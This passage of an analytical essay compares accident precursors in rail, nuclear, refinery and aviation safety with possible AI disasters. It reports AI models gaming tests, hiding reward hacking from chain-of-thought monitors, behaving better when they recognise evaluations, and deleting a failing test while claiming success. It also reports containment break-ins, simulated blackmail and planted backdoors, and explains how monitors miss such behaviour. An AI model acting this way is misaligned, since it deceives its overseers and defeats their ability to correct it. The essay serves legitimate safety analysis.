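The railway thesis compared causes directly, sorting those of 240 incidents that ended in injury, damage or neither into 21 types. Only three types (training, procedures and errors from lack of knowledge) varied significantly in frequency with the severity of the outcome. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such difference in 21 comparisons. A sample of 240 could also miss modest differences, so this is fairly good but not conclusive support for the hypothesis. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found matching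 patterns of causes on Dutch railways when it looked only at trains passing red signals. The hypothesis seems to hold best within one kind of hazard, where people do the same job with the same equipment.

Comparing whole companies is less informative. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large American airlines in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). From 1990 to early 1996, passengers were, if anything, slightly less likely to die on airlines with more non-fatal mishaps per flight. The correlation with death risk was −0.10 for minor incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. Fatal crashes are so rare that luck could explain this. USAir's death risk, for example, was about five times that of its main rivals from 1987 to 1996, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. The study is a good reason not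 to rank airlines by their minor incidents, but it does not address whether a particular incident had the same causes as a crash.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio cut off water to one of its two steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve meant to reduce it opened and closed nine times, then stuck open. Investigators later found that a relay was missing from the valve's control circuit, according to *Precursor Description and Data*, a record kept by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

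Cooling water was escaping through the valve. The pressure fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure. The operators apparently took the high level to mean that the system had plenty of water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After 20 to 25 minutes they realised that the relief valve was open and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

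Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A control room light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also saw a high water level in the pressurizer and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and the core was badly damaged. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the pumps. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events started almost identically.

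Several people had recognised the danger. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. In January 1978 an NRC official warned that operators were likely to make this mistake. In April 1978 an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, an electricity supplier, sent Babcock & Wilcox a report raising a similar concern, and the company took nine months to respond. The Kemeny Commission found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, but the company did not tell its customers. Inside the NRC, the commission wrote, the problem "fell between the cracks" of offices that rarely exchanged information.

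At Davis-Besse, engineers made sensible repairs to the one plant by installing the missing relay, watching for further false signals and planning extra alarms. But the two events also shared a human cause, which was that operators mistakenly trusted the pressurizer level. Correcting that meant sending new instructions to every plant with a similar reactor.

The NRC had also been concentrating on a different accident, a break in a large pipe. A study from the mid-1970s had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could damage the core just as badly. Regulators who follow Morone and Woodhouse's advice to plan for the worst credible accident may therefore prepare for the largest initial failure and neglect a small one that can end equally badly.

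### Texas City

Managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, had plenty of safety figures, but the figures measured the wrong hazard. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people.

The refinery's injury figures had looked good. Injury figures mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, which a company can reduce with handrails, gloves and lifting training, but these measures don't keep flammable liquid inside a tower. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker investigated safety at BP's American refineries. It found little relationship between everyday near misses and the circumstances that lead to a major disaster, according to NQA's *Death of the Safety Triangle* (2015), an article from a certification company.

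Some near misses at Texas City shared several steps with the explosion. The same stack had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade, and operators had often let the level in the tower rise too high during earlier start-ups. The usual measure of safety drew attention away from these informative precursors, because a manager who ranked incidents by injury would have put a sprained ankle above a release of vapour that hurt nobody. At Davis-Besse, people correctly identified an informative precursor but failed to pass on the lesson.

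### Estimating how close an event came to disaster

The NRC set up a programme in the summer of 1979 to look for precursors systematically. An expert committee had recommended more analysis of this kind in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

The process starts with the reports that nuclear plants must file about certain unusual events. Plants filed 165 in 2024, and reviewers screened out all but 24, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how analysts assess the remaining events. They take a model of the plant, treat the failures that occurred as certain, and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the core.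 If no accident had begun but some safety equipment was out of order, they calculate how much this increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a relief valve sticks open. Operators fail to close the second valve in time in one case in ten, and wrongly shut off the emergency pumps in one case in twenty. If core damage requires both errors, and the errors are independent, its probability is:

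1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

The first number is 1 because the valve did stick. The result is one in 200, which makes the event a significant precursor even though nobody was hurt. Better training that halved both error rates would reduce the probability to one in 800.

But the two errors might easily have the same cause. Operators who trust the pressurizer level have a reason both to miss a leak and to shut off the pumps. If nine in ten of those who miss the leak also shut off the pumps, the probability of both errors is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is 18 times as high.

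This method can pick out a few dangerous events from a large number of reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives a total of 63,005 events and conditions for 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 exceeded one in a million, 26 exceeded one in 1,000, and three exceeded one in ten. Counting reports alone could not have distinguished those 26 from the rest.

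Analysts can also add up the probabilities to estimate how often accidents will happen. In its first study, covering 1969 to 1979, the NRC put the rate of severe core damage at no more than 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. American plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island, so the upper estimate implies about 1.8 such accidents, and one had occurred. This is a weak check on the method, because Three Mile Island was one of the events used to calculate the estimate.

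The false signal at Davis-Besse in 1977 came from a type of control system that the NRC's main risk study had not considered, so analysts also learned from the event that their model was missing a step that could lead to an accident.

Software can have precursors of this kind too. In the essay *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, the risk analyst Epstein describes a study by the engineer Herb Hecht. Hecht found that all the software that failed when three rare conditions coincided had also failed, perhaps less severely, under two. Three-quarters of the software that failed under two had also failed under one. He also found that in well-tested systems, failures from rare conditions are more severe than other failures and make up a larger share of the total, because testing has removed the common ones. Developers will therefore see fewer precursors as they improve a system, and each one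 will deserve more attention.

### Lucky escapes

People can also wrongly treat a near miss as proof that their safeguards work. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making in organisations, gave volunteers accounts of a space mission whose manager had made questionable choices. The choices were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped disaster by luck. Volunteers gave the manager similar ratings after the lucky escape and the success, and much lower ones after the failure.

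In another of their experiments, people decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier drives had come through similar weather were more willing to take the risk, although everyone had the same estimate of the danger. Surviving a storm is some evidence that storms are survivable when nobody knows the odds, but these participants knew them, so the earlier drives should not have changed their decisions.

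Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley looked for the same pattern in American airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of danger. The researchers said in Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) that near misses "may masquerade as success". When managers believe they have succeeded, they stop looking for improvements. OpenAI's 2026 decision to keep its tests running after agents first reached the internet fits this pattern.

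AI users may make a similar mistake. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026), Kasneci and Kasneci argue that people rely on a system more after each satisfactory result, even if it has not become more reliable. Severe failures may be too rare to correct this overreliance, so its first clear sign could be a serious accident. Kasneci and Kasneci do not measure this, but their argument is consistent with Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

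### How aviation collects near misses

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects pilots' near-miss reports partly because of an accident that a warning about an earlier near miss could have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the way to Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

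Specialists in each branch of aviation now read the reports sent to NASA, remove anything that could identify the sender, and look for hazards. If they find one that needs attention, they alert an organisation with the authority to correct it. They also publish selected reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts in all, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Most of the work is therefore done by experts reading the reports, and the proposed equivalent for AI would need people who can tell which few matter.

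NASA says the reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars pilots from non-essential activities at critical stages of a flight. It also says they played a key role in developing crew resource management, which trains crews to work together and speak up about problems. But it calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved in the fifty years since the reports began, and no comparable aviation system went without them. There is fairly direct evidence that the reports changed rules and training. It is reasonable to infer that they also reduced the number of crashes, but nobody has measured that effect.

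### Precursors of AI disasters

The table extends the same comparison of causes to AI, and lists three possible disasters beside incidents that share some of their steps. The examples of fraud, attack planning and blackmail come from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

| Possible disaster | Observed precursors | Shared steps | Steps not publicly observed |
|---|---|---|---|
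| Mass misuse | A $25.6 million scam; attackers using AI to help plan bombings | Somebody with harmful aims gets useful help from AI | AI help that enables an attacker to make and use a weapon of mass casualties |
| Correlated failure of widely used models | A Waymo update that put one fault into thousands of cars; hidden instructions that hijack applications built on language models | One flaw affects many copies or products at once | Essential services in several industries failing together, with no working backup |
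| Loss of control | The containment failures of 2026; blackmail by models in simulated tests | A system exceeds its limits, gains access to other computers and carries on despite reasons to stop | A system that pursues a lasting aim and keeps itself running against its developer's efforts |

In mass misuse, small failures and disasters share their early steps. A scammer and a terrorist may both get past a model's refusals, so making refusals more reliable could stop both. But the terrorist must then obtain materials, make a weapon and release it, and a scam involves none of those steps. A fall in fraud would therefore be weak evidence about the risk of a biological attack, much as a fall in sprains was weak evidence about the danger from the tower at Texas City. The same caution applies to the fall in incidents per use that Trout and colleagues estimated.

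The nuclear method fits correlated failures most closely. When a widely used model fails, investigators can find out which hospitals, banks and other services depended on it and which of them had a working backup. They could then estimate the probability that the backups would have failed too. As in the reactor example, they would need to check whether the backups were independent, because two products from different companies may run on the same model.

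Loss of control is the hardest to analyse this way. OpenAI can measure how often its monitors raise an alert and how quickly its staff shut a system down. But one reason its agents did limited damage in July 2026 was that they were mostly trying to get a passing score. Their limited goal was not a safeguard with a known failure rate, and nobody can say how likely the next model is to pursue something more.

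An analyst could avoid guessing by assuming the worst about the model's aims and multiplying only the safeguards' failure rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitors miss one escape in ten and staff fail to stop one in twenty, whether or not it was detected. The product, one in 200, is a cautious upper limit only if the safeguards work equally well against every kind of system. Developers measure those rates on systems that are mostly careless, and a system that was trying to avoid detection might get past the monitors far more often.

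## Whether dangerous AI behaviour can escape notice

Correcting an AI model can make its remaining faults harder to find. Developers mostly correct a model by training it, which means scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends on what a person or a monitoring program can see, the model can score better either by behaving well or by misbehaving with fewer visible signs.

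Unlike the sailors in Kokotajlo's mutiny analogy, a model doesn't have to plan to escape notice. Its outputs vary, and some bad ones are harder to notice than others. Selection can make practices safer, but here it favours the failures that nobody notices. Training makes conspicuous failures rarer because they score badly, while inconspicuous ones keep their good scores and may become more common.

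Suppose a hypothetical model fails 100 times a month, and 80 of the failures are visible and reported while 20 are hidden. Its developer trains it on the visible failures and eliminates 64 of them. Reports fall by 80%, from 80 to 16, but total failures fall by only 64%, from 100 to 36, because the 20 hidden failures remain. Their share of all failures rises from a fifth to more than half. The model is safer, but by less than the drop in reports suggests.

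Suppose the training teaches the model to hide those 64 failures instead. Reports again fall from 80 to 16, but the model still fails 100 times a month, and 84 of those failures are hidden. A developer who sees only the reports cannot tell the two outcomes apart.

Which outcome is more likely depends partly on whether developers remove the reason for the failure. For example, a model may cheat on a programming task because the task is impossible and cheating earns a good score. Repairing the task removes that incentive, even when nobody is checking. If developers only penalise the cheating they notice, any cheating they miss still earns a good score.

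### Penalties on written reasoning

Google has measured this effect in a model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. Developers read the chain of thought for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut they did not intend. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

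During training, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the features in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Anyone who counted only the words would have thought the problem was shrinking. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. That drop of about 10% is much smaller than the 61% drop in words, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention.

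In a comparable run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts. The runs were small, so the effect in a full-sized model could be larger or smaller.

OpenAI had produced the same effect on purpose in a study it published in March 2025. A model being trained on programming tasks often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, and then did so. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed this intention, the model learned to keep cheating without revealing it. Google's accident shows that a developer can apply the same pressure unintentionally.

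In Google's run, Google could still find shortcuts that the chain of thought did not mention, because it had other evidence of what the model did. The danger is greatest for behaviour that leaves little other evidence, such as a choice that looks reasonable unless one knows why the model made it.

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried teaching models to admit when a hint has influenced them, before any training that might reward them for following it. One hint says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, when A is wrong. The method aims to keep the behaviour visible so that developers can correct its cause, but it doesn't stop a model from following bad hints.

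Models also differ in how well they can control what appears in their reasoning, and developers may learn this late. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test that measures it did not exist yet. Reasoning that showed no sign of misbehaviour was therefore weaker evidence of that model's good behaviour than people could have known at the time, though having the ability is not evidence that the model used it to hide anything.

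### Models that recognise a test

A developer who tests a model before release assumes that it will behave much the same way afterwards. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Many models can now recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which published test it was taking and obtained the answers. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (June 2026) reports that Chinese models showed almost no evaluation awareness until recently, but came close to American levels within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

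Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic has looked for this during safety audits, using tools that interpret its models' internal activity. It found that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three slightly older models were 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the source of these figures, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction matters because a test is too reassuring if the model becomes more careful during it, and too alarming if the model becomes reckless because it thinks nothing is real.

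A small experiment points to the first problem in a closely related model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

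In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 exploited a scoring flaw in an ordinary programming task. It seemed to overstate its results and exploit weak scoring about as often as the other model, and to be more honest mainly in tests it could recognise as traps. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

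The same post gives an example of how a human reviewer can miss a failure. The automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, and on a quick reading, the model's explanations made these look like false alarms. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered.

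An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It examined long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Some of the gap could exist because no test situation exactly matches a real one, but an experiment suggested that models' beliefs about a test's purpose also contribute. Telling a model what the test was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. The models with the largest gaps were those that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

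These results conflict with Fable 5.2's less than they first appear to. The line that made Fable 5.2 behave better described the benchmark as a measure of agent behaviour, so it revealed part of the test's purpose as well as its existence. Both findings are consistent with models adapting their behaviour to whatever the test appears to reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* offers some support for this. During training meant to improve a model's general abilities, the model began to mention safety tests more often. Its developers first thought it was concerned with whether the scenarios were real, but this did not seem to be the reason. In a simple test environment, it increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward rather than direct instructions.

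A model that guesses what its testers want is less sinister than one that hides a plan, but it poses a similar practical problem. Developers who correct a model until it passes a test may have taught it to recognise what the test is for. Real use doesn't have that purpose, so the corrected behaviour may not carry over.

Claude Mythos 5 adapted its answers about its break-in to its audience. Anthropic found that it admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note.

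### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can test detection more directly with model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a fault. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to misbehave only when a particular signal appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the fault. Training a model on examples of its own bad behaviour sometimes hid the fault instead, because the model became better at recognising the true signal and so behaved well in more of the tests.

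A more recent experiment was more encouraging about detection. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and ran it on eight of its production models, none of which attacked. It also ran the simulation on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flawed scoring, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. Without that result, Anthropic could not have ruled out that the simulation was unable to provoke any model to attack.

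The simulation can therefore detect at least one kind of fault. But Anthropic had trained that model to exploit scoring, not to behave well only when observed, and it attacked even though its instructions said it was in a test. A model that misbehaved only on real systems might have passed, as the other eight did. To measure how well a test finds hidden faults, researchers need to plant faults that are hard to find and use testers who don't know which models have them.

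### Failures that remain visible

For now, people who look for AI misbehaviour can find plenty of it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents helped people write software. About 2% of the sessions (roughly 170) contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of overstating success. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then told the user it had converted them all. That message would have misled a user who read nothing else, but the agent had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning.

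A model's written reasoning often reveals what its final answer leaves out, which is a strong argument for leaving that reasoning alone during training. The study also shows that developers can search ordinary use for failures without waiting for complaints. However, the 2% figures cover only cases reviewers could recognise, so they are lower limits on how often such behaviour happens.

Evidence from more capable models is mixed. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Both findings count against the idea that today's leading models routinely work to defeat oversight. The Gemini result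 is weaker evidence, because a model might behave well in such a test because it recognises it as one. The models in Anthropic's incidents were at least acting on real systems, though they often described them as simulated.

A model can also escape notice without concealing anything. The Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation flagged about 1% of the model's actions. After researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

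Reading the model's reasoning can still help a monitor. In another of the incidents, the same monitor would probably have missed the break-in if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and investigate whatever either of them flags. This would produce more false alarms, but a misleading explanation could fool only the monitor that reads the reasoning.

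The UK AI Security Institute has been tracking the properties of advanced models that make it possible to catch them misbehaving. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Methods that reveal most failures today may therefore reveal fewer in later models.

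### Evidence from inside a model

Interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity, could in principle reveal what its words and actions don't show. One tool Anthropic used on Mythos 5 describes that activity in ordinary language. Researchers applied it to the 234 actions for which the model had explicitly called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real, although the model had written nothing of the kind nearby.

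A second tool measured how closely the model's internal activity resembled the activity that usually comes before particular words. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Both tools' results suggest that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but the difference measured by the second is small, and the first sometimes produces false details.

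Tools like these are most useful while developers keep them out of training. If developers penalised a model whenever a tool detected deception, the model might become more honest, or it might deceive in ways the tool does not detect. This would repeat Google's accident with a different tool. Using a tool only for checking avoids that direct pressure, although developers may still be tempted to choose whichever version of a model gets the best readings.

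Developers can also gain confidence by showing that a model cannot hide much. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, describes tests of whether a model can work out its own circumstances and reason about how to avoid oversight. A model would need both abilities to deceive its developers successfully, so one that fails these tests very likely could not do so, whatever its aims. Google DeepMind made this argument for the Gemini models of the time.

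This approach doesn't require guessing a model's motives, but it gets weaker as models improve. For example, the first ability has apparently grown in Fable 5.2, which seems able to spot traps. The argument also assumes that the model tried its best, since one that deliberately failed would look incapable. Once a model passes the tests, its developer needs other evidence that it is safe.

### What a quiet record can show

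A period without reported failures is reassuring only to the extent that people would have noticed a failure. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model does or does not have a dangerous tendency, and the model then goes a year without a report. A model without the tendency would certainly have produced a quiet year. If monitors had a 90% chance of catching the tendency, a quiet year reduces its probability from 50% to about 9%:

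0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09

If monitors had only a 10% chance of catching it, the probability falls only to about 47%:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.47

A second year without detected incidents may add almost no evidence that an AI system is safe, because monitors that missed a dangerous tendency once will probably miss it again. More use of the system helps reveal rare failures that are easy to see, but it does not solve this problem. Developers have to measure separately how likely the monitors are to detect dangerous behaviour.

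A method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake could also be used to estimate how many AI failures go unnoticed. Suppose two teams review the same sample of ordinary use. One team reads the model's reasoning and finds 60 failures. The other looks only at the model's actions and finds 50, of which 30 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the failures the first team found, so it probably found about half of all failures. Since it found 50, the total is probably about 100. Together the teams found 80 different failures (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 escaped both.

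The estimate assumes that a failure one team misses is no harder than usual for the other team to find. That is reasonable for careless mistakes but much less so for a model that avoids leaving any evidence, in which case the true number of hidden failures would be higher than 20. A third method, such as an interpretability tool, would help if it depends on different evidence. Slipping known failures into the sample would also help, because it would directly measure how often the teams detect failures, at least those of similar subtlety.

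Developers already have some of the methods needed to detect dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of release, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Each method can miss failures, but if they keep producing similar results, a hidden failure would have to escape all of them in the same way. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is also starting to track the gap between tests and real use.

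Developers would have good evidence that hidden failures are rare if several independent methods found mostly the same failures, reviewers caught nearly all the subtle faults that others had planted, and a model behaved the same whatever it was told about being tested. They would need to repeat this work for each new model, because Fable 5.1 barely responded to a line about testing but its successor responded strongly.

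## Whether correction keeps pace with AI development

Morone and Woodhouse recount that persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and that evidence about lead and asbestos took longer. The delay slowed learning but did not prevent it. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and they judge that the average American consumer had less to worry about from pesticides in the 1980s than in the 1960s.

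The delay was survivable partly because farmers in 1970 were spraying the same DDT as in 1945, so old studies still applied. The harm also built up gradually, and much of it reversed after the spraying stopped. Bald eagles, for example, had been laying thin-shelled eggs because of DDT, and their numbers slowly recovered. Asbestos also stayed the same, so scientists could eventually establish the danger, but the cancer it causes appears decades after exposure, and the discovery came too late for people who had already breathed in the fibres.

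AI models change much faster than pesticides, so by the time a correction arrives, newer models may be able to do considerably more.

### How much AI changes during one loop

METR tracks AI ability with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. If the horizon doubles every D months, and the learning loop takes L months from failure to correction, the horizon grows in the meantime by a factor of:

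2^(L ÷ D)

METR first estimated D in March 2025, at about seven months. Trout and colleagues put it at roughly four months in their 2026 insurance report. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks because readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months as the earlier trend and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Four months therefore remains a reasonable value for D.

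The table applies the formula to three delays from earlier cases. The last column shows what would happen if the doubling time fell to two months.

| Delay | D = 7 months | D = 4 months | D = 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days (Waymo's first school-bus fix) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 170 days (average reporting delay for self-driving incidents) | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 8 months (from Anthropic's January break-in to its disclosure) | 2.2 | 4.0 | 16.0 |

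Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given delay, so an acceleration hurts a company that corrects problems slowly far more than one that corrects them quickly. The examples illustrate only the lengths of delays, because METR's tasks do not include driving.

Insurers already face this problem. They usually offer limited cover for a new risk and expand it as they collect data on losses. Trout and colleagues think this approach will not work for AI agents because the data will always describe older systems. They suggest basing prices partly on tests of the current system, much as cyber insurers can pay experts to attack a customer's network.

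### What the formula leaves out

The same number of doublings in the time horizon can represent a small or a large change in ability, so a fourfold increase does not mean that systems are four times as able, let alone four times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

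The doubling time seems fairly solid for the tasks METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the doubling time D is four months, a 10% error in either direction would put the growth factor for an eight-month delay between about 3.5 and 4.7.

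Unlike much ordinary work, METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and computer security, and AI does worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google, including figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, so D may be well above four months for everyday research work.

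Many corrections carry over to new models. A test environment with no internet connection can also contain the next model, unless that model can break out, and developers can rerun a test for flattery on every release. Corrections to a model's learned behaviour are less likely to last, because the next model may learn something different.

Slow correction leaves a backlog of faults, whose size depends partly on how many corrections carry over to later models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company releases a model every four months, that each has 12 new faults, and that each fault takes eight months to correct. The company then adds three faults a month and has about 24 awaiting correction at any time (3 × 8). If it released models twice as often, with as many new faults in each, the backlog would be 48. But if earlier corrections prevented nine of the 12 faults in each release, the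 backlog would fall from 24 to six. Cutting the correction time from eight months to two would reduce it by the same amount.

As with DDT, the company keeps learning in all these cases. A backlog of 24 mild faults may be tolerable for years, but even one unfixed fault may be too many if it could cause a disaster.

### Evidence that development is speeding up

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, which here was OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

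This need not mean that AI will keep improving at the new rate. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, developers of safety measures face one unusually large jump rather than a permanently shorter doubling time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. Loss is also a poor guide to how quickly AI as a whole is changing. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models became far more capable through later stages of training.

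METR judged in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

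Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. If they are right, AI could take over the research before developers have corrected a failure that happens in December 2026 and takes eight months to fix.

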